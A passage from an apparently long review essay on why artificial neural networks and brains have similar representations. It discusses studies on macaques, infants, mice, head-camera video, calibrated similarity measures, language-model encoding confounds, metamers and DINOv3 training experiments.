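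The hypothesis is also so broad that it can accommodate almost any match or mismatch after the fact, because architecture, tasks, data and bodies all count as constraints. It leaves open how much of the match comes from human-made data. Researchers can test it if they decide in advance how much two systems' constraints overlap, and then check whether their representations diverge as the overlap shrinks. Bosch and colleagues recommend this kind of broader sampling, including other species and less familiar senses.

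### Monkeys and infants

The vision networks of Yamins and colleagues predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys, which don't write, take photographs or assign labels. In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), Conwell, McMahon and colleagues tested whether language models could also predict responses in monkeys. They showed the same 1,000 photographs to four people and six macaques. Sixteen language models received captions of the photographs, while 13 vision networks trained without labels received the photographs. Ten other networks had learned from images paired with text. The table gives the average encoding scores.

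| Recordings | Vision networks | Language models | Image-and-text networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque primary visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted high-level visual activity about equally well in humans and macaques, and did much worse in early visual areas. Models that better predicted human responses also tended to better predict macaque responses (a rank correlation of 0.64). Monkeys can't silently describe a picture to themselves, so silent captioning is not needed to explain why captions predict visual activity.

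Conwell and colleagues designed the study to test whether language has reshaped human vision. They reason that if language models predict monkey vision in the same way, the models' success at predicting human vision can't be evidence that language reshaped it. They think language more likely reflects the statistics of the visual world.

The human-data explanation, however, is about what shaped the networks. Human data could make a network resemble a human brain, and the network would then also resemble a monkey brain because the two species have similar visual systems. The macaque results are compatible with this but limit which human choices could be responsible. A distinction that exists only in human language or culture can't explain a match with monkeys. Interests that people share with other primates still could, but those interests may themselves come from a shared world, similar tasks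 and a common inheritance.

Part of the match seems to be specific to humans. Conwell and colleagues compared how well macaque recordings, a vision network and a language model explained variation in human high-level visual responses. Of the variation that any of the three explained, 67% was shared between the macaque recordings and at least one of the models, 18% was explained only by the vision network, and 15% only by the language model. Since vision contributed slightly more than language, they conclude that language isn't the main difference between the species.

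The reverse analysis gives some reason for doubt, because the language model alone explained almost nothing in the macaque responses. Captions may therefore capture something in human cortex that is missing in macaques. But the human recordings also covered much more of the brain, with almost 30,000 voxels in high-level areas compared with 394 macaque recording sites. The language models' advantage was clearest in regions that the macaque electrodes may not have sampled well, such as one that responds to bodies.

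Infants are another useful comparison because they have seen human surroundings but can't yet speak. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 101 awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories. The pattern of similarities between pictures in the infants' ventral visual cortex correlated with the adult pattern at 0.58. The infants' brains already distinguished animate from inanimate things to some extent, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour and simple aspects of shape. A deep network's representations also matched the infants'.

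Some categories therefore exist in the brain before people learn their names, and captions and labels may largely record such categories. But the distinction between animate and inanimate things strengthened with age, from a correlation of 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Experience, possibly including language, could still contribute a great deal.

### Mice

Mice are a harder test because they are more distantly related to people and have much blurrier vision. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) compared networks with recordings from six visual areas in mice shown 118 natural scenes, 50 times each. They used how well one mouse's neurons could predict another's as the ceiling for the networks' scores. A deep network that earlier researchers had borrowed from primate studies reached 56% of this ceiling, while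 the best new network reached 90%.

The network that best matched mouse brains used only the first four layers of AlexNet and learned from low-resolution images without labels. Deeper networks match macaque brains better, and for macaques it makes little difference whether the network learns with labels. This is evidence for the Umwelt hypothesis, since bringing a network's constraints closer to those of a mouse improved its match with mice. A network's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects was unrelated to how well it matched mice, which also makes sense because mice have no use for those categories.

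But the best network had still learned from ImageNet photographs. Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the labels leaves images that are themselves human-centred.

Their other results suggest that the photographs contributed only part of the match. One small network scored 32.8% with random weights and 39.5% after the most successful training, so it reached more than four-fifths of its best score before it had learned from any photographs.

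Nayebi and colleagues also trained networks on what a simulated rodent would see in a computer-generated maze. A network trained on the maze images with contrastive learning matched mouse neurons about as well as one trained on ImageNet with labels. Contrastive learning on ImageNet gave a better match than either. ImageNet's greater variety is a more likely reason for this advantage than the human interests it reflects, because it is hard to see why human interests would help to explain the brain of a mouse. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that the maze images need to be more realistic.

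### Cameras on children's heads

Studies of monkeys and mice compare networks with animal brains instead of human ones, but most of the networks were still trained on pictures taken by people. Another approach is to train networks on images from head-mounted cameras, which record whatever is in front of the wearer without anyone choosing and framing each shot.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 31 months. They trained separate networks on each child's video, without labels, and tested them on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places. On average, the networks reached 65–70% of the performance of a similar network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network.

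The child-trained networks also grouped animals, vehicles, food and clothing into broad clusters without being given any categories. They performed about as well as a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. So networks can learn many of the categories people use without carefully chosen photographs.

These networks relied more on backgrounds and less on the main object than the network trained on all of ImageNet. The cause may be a lack of varied backgrounds, since networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, even though photographers usually put the main object in the middle.

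Orhan and Lake did not compare their networks with brain recordings, but Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on video from the same collection and tested them on monkey neurons. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes the result as "weaker but generally maintained neural predictivity". Most of the match therefore seems to remain when the training images were not taken by photographers. The drop is harder to interpret, because the video is also blurrier and less varied than ImageNet and shows only a few homes.

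People also still shape much of what head cameras record. Orhan and Lake point out that the children turned towards things that interested them and picked up objects they wanted to see, so they partly chose what the network learned from. They also lived among furniture, toys and picture books that adults had made for people. A defender of the human-data explanation can reasonably say that these networks still learned about a human world from a human point of view. Satellite images and microscope images of cells are further from that point of view. So are the inputs to the networks for touch, smell and swimming that researchers have compared with animal brains.

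## How much of the measured similarity needs explaining

All four explanations assume that networks and brains are similar enough that the similarity needs explaining. But similarity scores can be high for reasons that have little to do with shared representations, and some of the best-known results show less similarity once researchers correct for this.

### Chance similarity in large networks

Centred kernel alignment can give a high score even to pure noise. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that several other measures have the same problem, so wider networks look more alike even if they are unrelated.

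Deeper networks also have an advantage. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With more layers, there are more chances of a high score by luck:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest chance score}] \;\le\; \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Here μ is the average chance score for one pair of layers, σ measures how much such scores vary, *M* is the number of pairs, and *C* is a constant. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the second term is about a quarter larger for the deeper networks.

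Gröger and his colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high the score gets when the images and captions are unrelated. Suppose a vision network processes 1,024 images and a language network processes their captions. The researchers first compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *T*. They then shuffle the captions, so that each image goes with another image's caption, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between images and captions but leaves the number of units, layers and inputs unchanged.

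With 200 shuffles, they have 200 chance scores and one real one. They sort all 201 and take the 191st, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.05, the same real score would become 0.47. A perfect score stays at 1, and two unrelated networks score above zero at most 5% of the time. It's important to calibrate the final highest score, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best would still favour deep networks.

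Gröger and his colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original Platonic experiment. With centred kernel alignment, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Most of this trend also disappeared with several other measures that compare the whole arrangement of the inputs. But the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours for each input still correlated with capability at about 0.85. The chance level for this measure is only about 1%, so there was little to correct.

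According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. The hypothesis is named after Aristotle because he was Plato's student and wrote about relations between things.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, question part of this account and argue that some of the effect of width is genuine. They say real networks are too structured for results about random noise to explain why wider ones score higher. In their model, each object has a small set of attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of directions that stand for those attributes. A wider network has room to keep these directions nearly at right angles, so they interfere less, and the similarities it assigns between objects reflect their shared attributes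 more accurately.

Their model could also explain why representations match more closely in which objects are neighbours than in the distances between objects. Objects that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, but the exact distances depend on how much weight each network gives to each attribute.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Even the agreement about neighbours may partly reflect the small size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items make up about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can agree on it because there is no closer match.

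Koepke and her colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with much larger collections. The overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. For example, when the collection contains more cars, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be one photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just caused by having more items.

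An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. The overlap also stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always contain 1% of the items. So vision and language models do share some structure, mostly the broad grouping of things into kinds.

They also tested whether the language models lacked information by giving them longer descriptions of each image. Their agreement with the vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by centred kernel alignment, but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis. Vision and language models matched most closely, with a correlation of 0.75, when only three directions of variation were compared. Including all the directions lowered the correlation to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions,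 so those directions weren't noise.

The trend for more capable language models to agree more with vision models also looks weaker. With a collection of a million items and ten neighbours, language models that were better at predicting text no longer agreed more with vision models. In the original small collection, newer language models fell below the trend when Koepke and her colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction.

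*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws a different line between what converges and what does not. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of which items are near each other with global measures of distance, so both the scale and the kind of information changed at once. The 2026 paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all 1,024 items in each network into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links the two trees share.

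After calibration, this overlap increased with capability much as the overlap in neighbours did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs of models. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two networks agreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y \rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

*D* is the link's length in each network after rescaling, and τ here sets how much disagreement is acceptable. If a link is 10% longer in one network, its weight is 0.91 with τ = 1 but 0.39 with τ = 0.1. Lowering τ must lower the score, but it also flattened the score's increase with capability, which is more informative. Networks seem to converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely they are related.

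However, the tree is partly a local measure. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so it's not surprising that the two measures agree. The study by You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 items, so its results don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

### What follows for brains

None of these three critiques used brain recordings, and they don't all apply to brain comparisons in the same way. Researchers test encoding scores on new inputs, where an unrelated network scores about zero on average, however wide it is. The inflation from width therefore mainly affects measures such as centred kernel alignment, which Shen and colleagues used when they found that brain similarity keeps rising with performance. Better models are often wider and deeper, so this result in particular needs a calibrated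 check.

Searching for the best layer also affects encoding scores, unless researchers pick the layer using separate data. The problem is small for Yamins and colleagues' original network, which had only four layers, but could matter more for recent models with dozens of layers.

The distinction between coarse and fine agreement is probably the most important one for brains. Many brain experiments use between a few dozen and a few thousand inputs, so a network could score well by getting the broad groups right. Chen and Bonner found that fewer than ten dimensions per network accounted for almost all of the match measured by representational similarity analysis, which suggests something similar. But categories don't explain the whole match, since Yamins and colleagues' network predicted monkey neurons better than perfect category labels did.

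### What a linear map leaves out

A linear map can hide large differences between a network and the brain because it only has to use the parts of the network that help predict brain activity. Suppose a voxel responds only to the number of people in a picture. One network represents only that number, while another also represents a thousand features that the brain ignores. With enough data, both networks will get a perfect score, because the map can give the extra features a weight of zero.

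An encoding score measures how much of the brain's activity a network can account for. Chen and Bonner tested the reverse, how much of the network's activity has a counterpart in the brain, and most network dimensions scored near zero. A network can therefore have a high encoding score even if most of its dimensions score near zero on the reverse test.

Linear maps can also make systems look less similar than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studied the idea that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, so that one unit might respond to both cats and cars. Two networks could then have the same features but mix them differently across their units. If a unit in one network mixes three independent features equally, its correlation with a unit that carries just one of them is 1/√3,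 or about 0.58.

To separate the features, Longon and his colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For one person in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using these features instead of the original units improved predictions of activity in the higher visual cortex by 13.9% for a convolutional network and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns.

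Longon and his colleagues suggest that mixing could explain why the most accurate vision networks match the brain less well. That is speculative, and they acknowledge that the autoencoder may have created new features instead of recovering existing ones. But the possibility of mixing means that a low score isn't conclusive evidence that two systems differ.

### Confounds in language experiments

Language experiments have a more basic problem, because very simple properties of the text and the experiment can predict brain activity. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), re-examined three of the datasets Schrimpf and colleagues had used. It focused on the short passages, where GPT2-xl had come close to 100% of the noise ceiling.

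Brain scans taken close together in time tend to resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, sentences from the same passage end up in both. A model can then predict the response to a test sentence just by identifying its neighbours. Feghhi and his colleagues built a trivial feature that contained only information about which sentences were close together in time. With randomly assigned sentences, this feature predicted the recordings better than the language models did and accounted for most of what the models explained.

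They then kept neighbouring sentences together when splitting the data. Under this stricter test, untrained language models explained nothing beyond sentence length and position in the passage. For trained models, most of the score came from length, position and fixed word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. Sentence structure and context-dependent word senses added only a little.

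This considerably weakens the architectural explanation for language, which relies largely on the scores of untrained models. The small contribution of sentence structure also fits Fodor and colleagues' results on word order.

The conclusion may not extend to every dataset. A model has more context to use when people listen to a long story than when they read a passage of a few sentences. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, the models significantly predicted activity in the brain's language regions and well beyond them.

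The study also tested possible reasons for the match. The layers' encoding scores did not follow the pattern of surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, as they should if the match came from predicting words. Nor did they follow the number of dimensions each layer uses, as they should if it came from compressing information. The researchers favour a simpler reading in which models and brains share stable information about word meanings, so the match is robust but weaker evidence of shared computations.

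*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correlation with brain activity is specific to models of human language, which is a reason not to dismiss the match altogether. Shared word meanings could explain this specificity, but sentence length and position can't, because they would also be available to a model trained on other kinds of sequence.

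### Easy features and important features

Even after similarity scores are corrected for chance and confounds, the activity that a network and a brain share may not be the part that matters to what they compute. Most measures give more weight to features that cause large variations in activity. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature can cause large variations without being especially important to the computation.

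They illustrate this with small networks that performed two separate tasks on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report one input, and the hard task was to decide whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned to do both perfectly on new lists, and both answers came from the same layer. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

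The gap arose partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers taught the hard task first. Hard features can also take several forms that no linear map can turn into each other, which spreads their variance over more dimensions.

A short calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two systems share an easy feature but compute completely different hard features. Each feature has two equally likely values, all of them are independent, and the systems' activity contains nothing else. If the easy feature has variance *vₑ* and each hard feature has variance *vₕ*, the correlation between the two tables of squared distances is

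$$r = \frac{v_e^2}{v_e^2 + v_h^2}$$

With ten times as much variance in the easy feature, the correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. Representational similarity analysis would make the two systems look almost identical, although they share only one of their two tasks. If they shared the hard feature instead and had different easy ones, the correlation would be about 0.01.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some cases, networks that had learned the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easier tasks.

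Nearly any network will learn the easiest features, which could explain why such different architectures match the brain about equally well. The noise ceiling can also be too low. If two people compute the same thing in ways that a linear map can't translate, each person's brain activity will predict the other's poorly, and researchers will count some meaningful activity as noise. A network could then reach the ceiling without performing the computation the two people share.

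It's still unclear whether brains have the same bias, because nobody has a full list of the features a brain computes. Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that responses in the human visual cortex contain thousands of components with steadily decreasing variance, and that weak components can drive decisions. They also note that their networks did use the easy features, so a match on those features is real, but it may cover only a small part of what the two systems do.

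### Inputs designed to expose differences

Ordinary photographs can hide differences between networks and brains because the features in them tend to occur together. A network might recognise a dog by its fur and a person might recognise it by its shape, but since most dogs have both, the network and the person will respond similarly. Researchers can look for such differences with metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent.

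Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks that process images or sounds. They started with a natural input *x* and searched for a different input *x′* that produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer *f*:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \lVert f(z) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The search began from noise, so *x′* only had to resemble *x* in ways that mattered to the network. A person whose visual system ignored the same differences as the network should recognise *x′* as the same object as *x*. But people often couldn't recognise metamers generated from late layers. This happened with many networks, including ones trained without labels. Changes to training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

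Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the easiest for people. So each network seems to ignore some differences that other networks don't, and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. A network's score on standard brain comparisons was also only weakly related to how recognisable its metamers were. A network can therefore have a high encoding score for natural images and still treat unusual images very differently from the brain.

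In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) recorded brain responses to 284 artificial images, such as noise patterns and gratings, in the same eight people who had viewed photographs for the Natural Scenes Dataset. This let them fit linear maps on the photographs and test them on a very different kind of image.

Models that predicted responses to the photographs about equally well differed on the artificial images, where networks trained without labels predicted the responses better than networks trained to name categories. Researchers who test only on photographs may therefore wrongly conclude that a factor such as labelling makes no difference.

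These tests show that the match is limited, but it could still be real. Most networks weren't trained on images like noise and gratings, and metamers come from a deliberate search for differences that a network fails to detect. Nobody can run the same search on a human brain, so we don't know how strange one brain's metamers would look to another person.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

A defender of strong convergence can reply that the choice of measure matters less for systems that solve hard tasks. If Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply, a good score on a lenient measure, such as a linear map, implies a good score on a strict one. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that different measures often lead to similar conclusions and that theoretical results connect some of the measures.

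This defence works best when the linear match is almost perfect, which it isn't between networks and brains. Different measures have also given conflicting answers about whether better vision networks are becoming more or less brain-like. Even agreement between measures would be weaker evidence than it seems, because it could come from a shared bias. Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias towards easy features with several measures.

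Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless consider it possible that convergence reflects real constraints on what systems can compute and learn efficiently. They give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, though slowly. A system can therefore in principle do any computation with activity that looks meaningless from outside. If representations could look like almost anything, we need to explain why those of brains and networks are so often readable with a simple linear map.

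### What remains to be explained

In vision, substantial similarity still needs explaining, because neither chance nor category labels can fully account for how well networks predict the responses of monkey neurons to new images. We need to explain why networks and brains group natural images in similar ways and share some features beyond those groups. There is less need to explain why they would have the same detailed geometry or keep converging as networks grow, because the evidence for both is weak.

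Much less of the measured similarity needs explaining in language. Most of the score for short passages comes from timing, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words. Only the word meanings and a small contribution from context need one of the four explanations, and a network has to learn both from text.

A coarse match is also harder to trace to a single cause. Human captions, the statistics of the world and the demands of recognising objects would each lead a network to separate animals from furniture. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change one factor while holding the others fixed, and to look at finer distinctions for which they predict different results.

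## Experiments that vary one factor at a time

Few studies have changed one factor while holding the others fixed, partly because training large networks from scratch is expensive. Most compare ready-made networks, which differ in several ways at once.

### Why ready-made networks can't isolate a cause

Suppose a convolutional network that learned to label a million photographs has an encoding score of 0.30, and a transformer that learned to match 400 million photographs with their captions scores 0.35. If the effects of architecture, task and data simply add up, then

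$$0.35 - 0.30 = \Delta_{\text{architecture}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} + \Delta_{\text{data}}$$

We cannot work out three separate effects from one difference in scores. The transformer design could account for the whole difference of 0.05, or it could have lowered the score by 0.03 while the extra photographs raised it by 0.08.

Comparing hundreds of networks solves this problem only if the factors vary independently, and often they don't. For example, engineers tend to train transformers on larger collections of images. The effect of one factor may also depend on another, since a design that helps a network learn from a thousand images could make no difference with a million.

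Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing existing networks that differ in only one respect, or by training new ones. Training new networks gives more control because the researchers decide exactly what changes.

### Eight versions of one network

Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images.

Five of the versions learned from the same 1.7 billion everyday images and ranged in size from 21 million to 7 billion weights. The other three had the same design, 300 million weights each, and the same number of training steps. Each learned from 10 million images of a single type: everyday images, satellite images, or microscope images of cells.

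The researchers compared the networks with fMRI recordings from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and with MEG recordings from four people who viewed 22,500 pictures of 1,800 kinds of object. They used the encoding score and two measures of whether a network's layers follow the same order as the brain's processing:

- The spatial score uses the fMRI data. For each place in the brain, the researchers found the layer that best predicted its activity. They then correlated the layer's depth with the distance of that place from the primary visual cortex.
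- The temporal score uses the MEG data. For each layer, they found the time after an image appeared at which the layer best predicted brain activity, and correlated that time with the layer's depth.

Distance from the primary visual cortex is only a rough guide to when a region takes part in processing, as Raugel and colleagues acknowledge.

### The effects of training and size

Training the largest network raised its mean encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09. These scores are raw correlations averaged over many voxels, including some far from the visual cortex. The best voxel reached 0.45. The untrained network had a third of the trained network's correlation, so it explained roughly a ninth as much variation. Architecture contributed something, but much less than in Kazemian's wide convolutional networks.

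In the published version of the study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other vision models. These included convolutional networks, transformers trained with and without labels, and models trained on images paired with text. The trained versions scored higher on all three measures, and their scores varied less than those of the untrained versions. Raugel and colleagues suspect that the untrained versions varied because of their different inductive biases. Training seems to reduce the differences that come from architecture.

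Training also put the layers in a brain-like order. Before training, the spatial and temporal scores were negative, so the deepest layers tended to match early visual processing. After training, the spatial score was about 0.4 and the temporal score was 0.96, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.84. The earlier *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* similarly found that architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but that the layers matched the brain's order only after training on object categories.

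The order may depend on the training task, though. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different training can have similar encoding scores and very different layouts. The layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, followed the order of the visual cortex. Networks trained to classify or segment images departed from that order in unexpected ways. Raugel and colleagues found similar spatial scores across their seven additional models, so it is unclear how general this difference is.

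Raugel and colleagues measured when during training the network's score for matching each brain region reached half of its final value. Regions near the primary visual cortex reached this point early and prefrontal regions late. The correlation between this time and a region's distance from the primary visual cortex was 0.91. The researchers infer that a network learns low-level representations quickly but needs far more data to learn high-level ones.

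Part of this pattern may come from defining the halfway point as half of the final score. Across all voxels, the final score was 0.09, so the halfway point was 0.045. But the network started at 0.03, so it reached that point after only a quarter of its improvement. A region that an untrained network already predicts fairly well needs little learning to get to half of its final score. Untrained networks do best in early visual areas, which may partly explain why those areas reached the halfway point sooner. Either way, the result fits the view that architecture contributes most to early vision and learning contributes most to later stages.

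The regions that the network matched last were also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). They tend to have a thicker cortex, slower activity and less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training a network may mimic some of the brain's development. But they selected only 15 regions, and all these properties tend to change together between sensory and prefrontal cortex, so the correlations may all reflect the same trend.

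Size had a much smaller effect than training. Among four networks that learned from the same images for the same number of steps, the encoding scores were:

| Weights | Mean encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A roughly fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about 11%, and each step up added less than the one before. The score rose most in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. As with language models, some of the improvement could come simply from giving the linear map more variables.

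Oddly, the network with 7 billion weights had a final score of 0.09, below even the smallest of these four. Raugel and colleagues don't explain why. The difference means the gains from training and size shouldn't be combined into a single trend.

### Everyday, satellite and cell images

The comparison of image types comes closest to testing whether the similarity comes from shared statistics or from human-made data. Training improved all three scores for all three types of image. Even networks trained only on satellite photographs or only on images of fluorescent cells became more similar to a human brain viewing ordinary scenes. Raugel and colleagues conclude that very different environments share enough low-level statistics for early visual representations to start forming.

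This is good evidence for the shared-statistics explanation, at least for simple features. The satellite images were a random sample from a large collection, so no photographer had centered a dog or a face in them, but they still contained edges and textures to learn from.

The network trained on everyday images nevertheless ended up with the highest encoding, spatial and temporal scores. Raugel and colleagues report that it had this advantage in every region they studied, from the primary visual cortex to Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that everyday images resemble what people see, whereas human brains have not been trained on satellite or cell images.

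But people also chose the "everyday" images. They came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, and engineers selected 1.7 billion of them from a pool of about 17 billion. People had judged most of these scenes worth photographing and sharing. No one made that judgment about the scenes in the satellite pictures, but those pictures also lack animals, furniture, horizons and the view from eye level, so the experiment doesn't show which difference gave everyday images their advantage.

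Because the advantage appears in the primary visual cortex, at least some of the benefit of everyday images probably comes from simple properties such as colour and texture. A preference for photographing children or pets should matter less to the edge-detecting neurons there than to neurons in higher areas. Photographers influence the simple properties too, for instance by holding the camera level.

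Raugel and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the advantage reflects low-level statistics or meanings typical of human experience. They add that it could also arise because the everyday images resemble DINOv3's original training data. If engineers had adjusted the training method to suit such images, the method might work less well on others.

The brain recordings create a similar problem, because the people in the scanner viewed everyday scenes and objects. Such images were unfamiliar to the satellite-trained network but resembled the other network's training images. Raugel and colleagues propose recording brain activity while people view images that aren't centred on human life. If the satellite-trained network did relatively better on satellite images, familiarity with the test images would explain part of the difference.

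A more direct test of human selection would use the same places for both sets of training images. One network could learn from photographs that people took there, and another from images taken by cameras pointing in random directions at similar heights. The objects, lighting and textures would then be much the same. If the first network still resembled the brain more closely, that would be evidence that people's choices of what to photograph contribute to the resemblance.

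Raugel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Its training experiments used a single family of networks, which process images in stages by design. All the participants were adults, and fMRI and MEG average over many neurons. The training task also never changed, so the experiment can't test whether hard tasks force networks and brains towards the same solution.

### Architecture matters more when data are scarce

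The amount of training helps explain why results on architecture vary. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans, including electrode recordings, fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

Most of the networks came from the earlier study by Gokce and Schrimpf, who had trained a range of designs on samples of 1 to 300 images per category from ImageNet and EcoSet, another labelled collection. The pair had also varied one convolutional network from one-sixteenth to four times its normal width. Researchers could therefore follow one design as the data increased, or compare several designs trained on the same amount of data.

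With few training images, architecture made a large difference. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback connections inspired by the visual cortex, matched the brain well after very little training, while vision transformers matched it less well. The gap shrank with more training, and some transformers eventually overtook CORnet-S. More training images improved the match more than more weights did, though all of these improvements levelled off.

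This helps explain why transformers lag behind convolutional networks before training but not afterwards: a suitable architecture can partly substitute for data.

Gokce and colleagues also tested whether the levelling-off was due to a limit of the architecture. They further trained already trained networks both to recognise objects and to predict brain recordings. For one small vision transformer, the average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535 of the noise ceiling, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. So the architecture allowed a slightly better match than ordinary training had produced. The drop in accuracy is some evidence against the claim that better object recognition requires more brain-like representations, but both changes are small.

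Before this extra training, networks that were more accurate at recognising objects tended to match the brain better, though the gains were smaller among the most accurate networks. That contrasts with the decline Linsley's group found in monkey recordings. Gokce and colleagues averaged over brain regions and datasets, which could hide a decline in one region, so the two results may not conflict.

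Scores rose most when Gokce and colleagues used more brain recordings to fit the linear map, which left the networks themselves unchanged. Comparing encoding scores from different studies is therefore risky, because a higher score may come from a longer experiment rather than a more brain-like network.

### Training images and the variety of a visual diet

Colin Conwell and his colleagues had earlier made two large comparisons of ready-made networks. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, from 2021, covered 72 networks and 16 regions of the human visual system. Removing convolution made very little difference, even in MLP-mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The training task had clear effects, and networks trained to name categories or trained without labels did relatively well.

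Their 2024 study compared architectures, training objectives and training images on a larger scale. According to Höfling and colleagues, it showed that very different architectures can match the brain about equally well. The variety of images a network had learned from, its "visual diet", affected the match most consistently. The DINOv3 experiments also gave the data an important role, but a comparison of existing networks can control for other differences only as far as the available models allow.

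A larger training set is not necessarily a more varied one. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compares two architectures and four training collections. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images predicted neural responses better than networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, 400 million images paired with text, or 1.8 million pictures of places. The training task also differed for at least the images paired with text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

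The Instagram result is slightly surprising if the human-data explanation is right, since those pictures are a very direct record of what people like to photograph. But people also made ImageNet, and its images mostly show objects close up and near the centre. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* suggests that such views may be important for learning features of objects. A smaller collection that people organised around objects could then be more useful than a huge number of unsorted snapshots.

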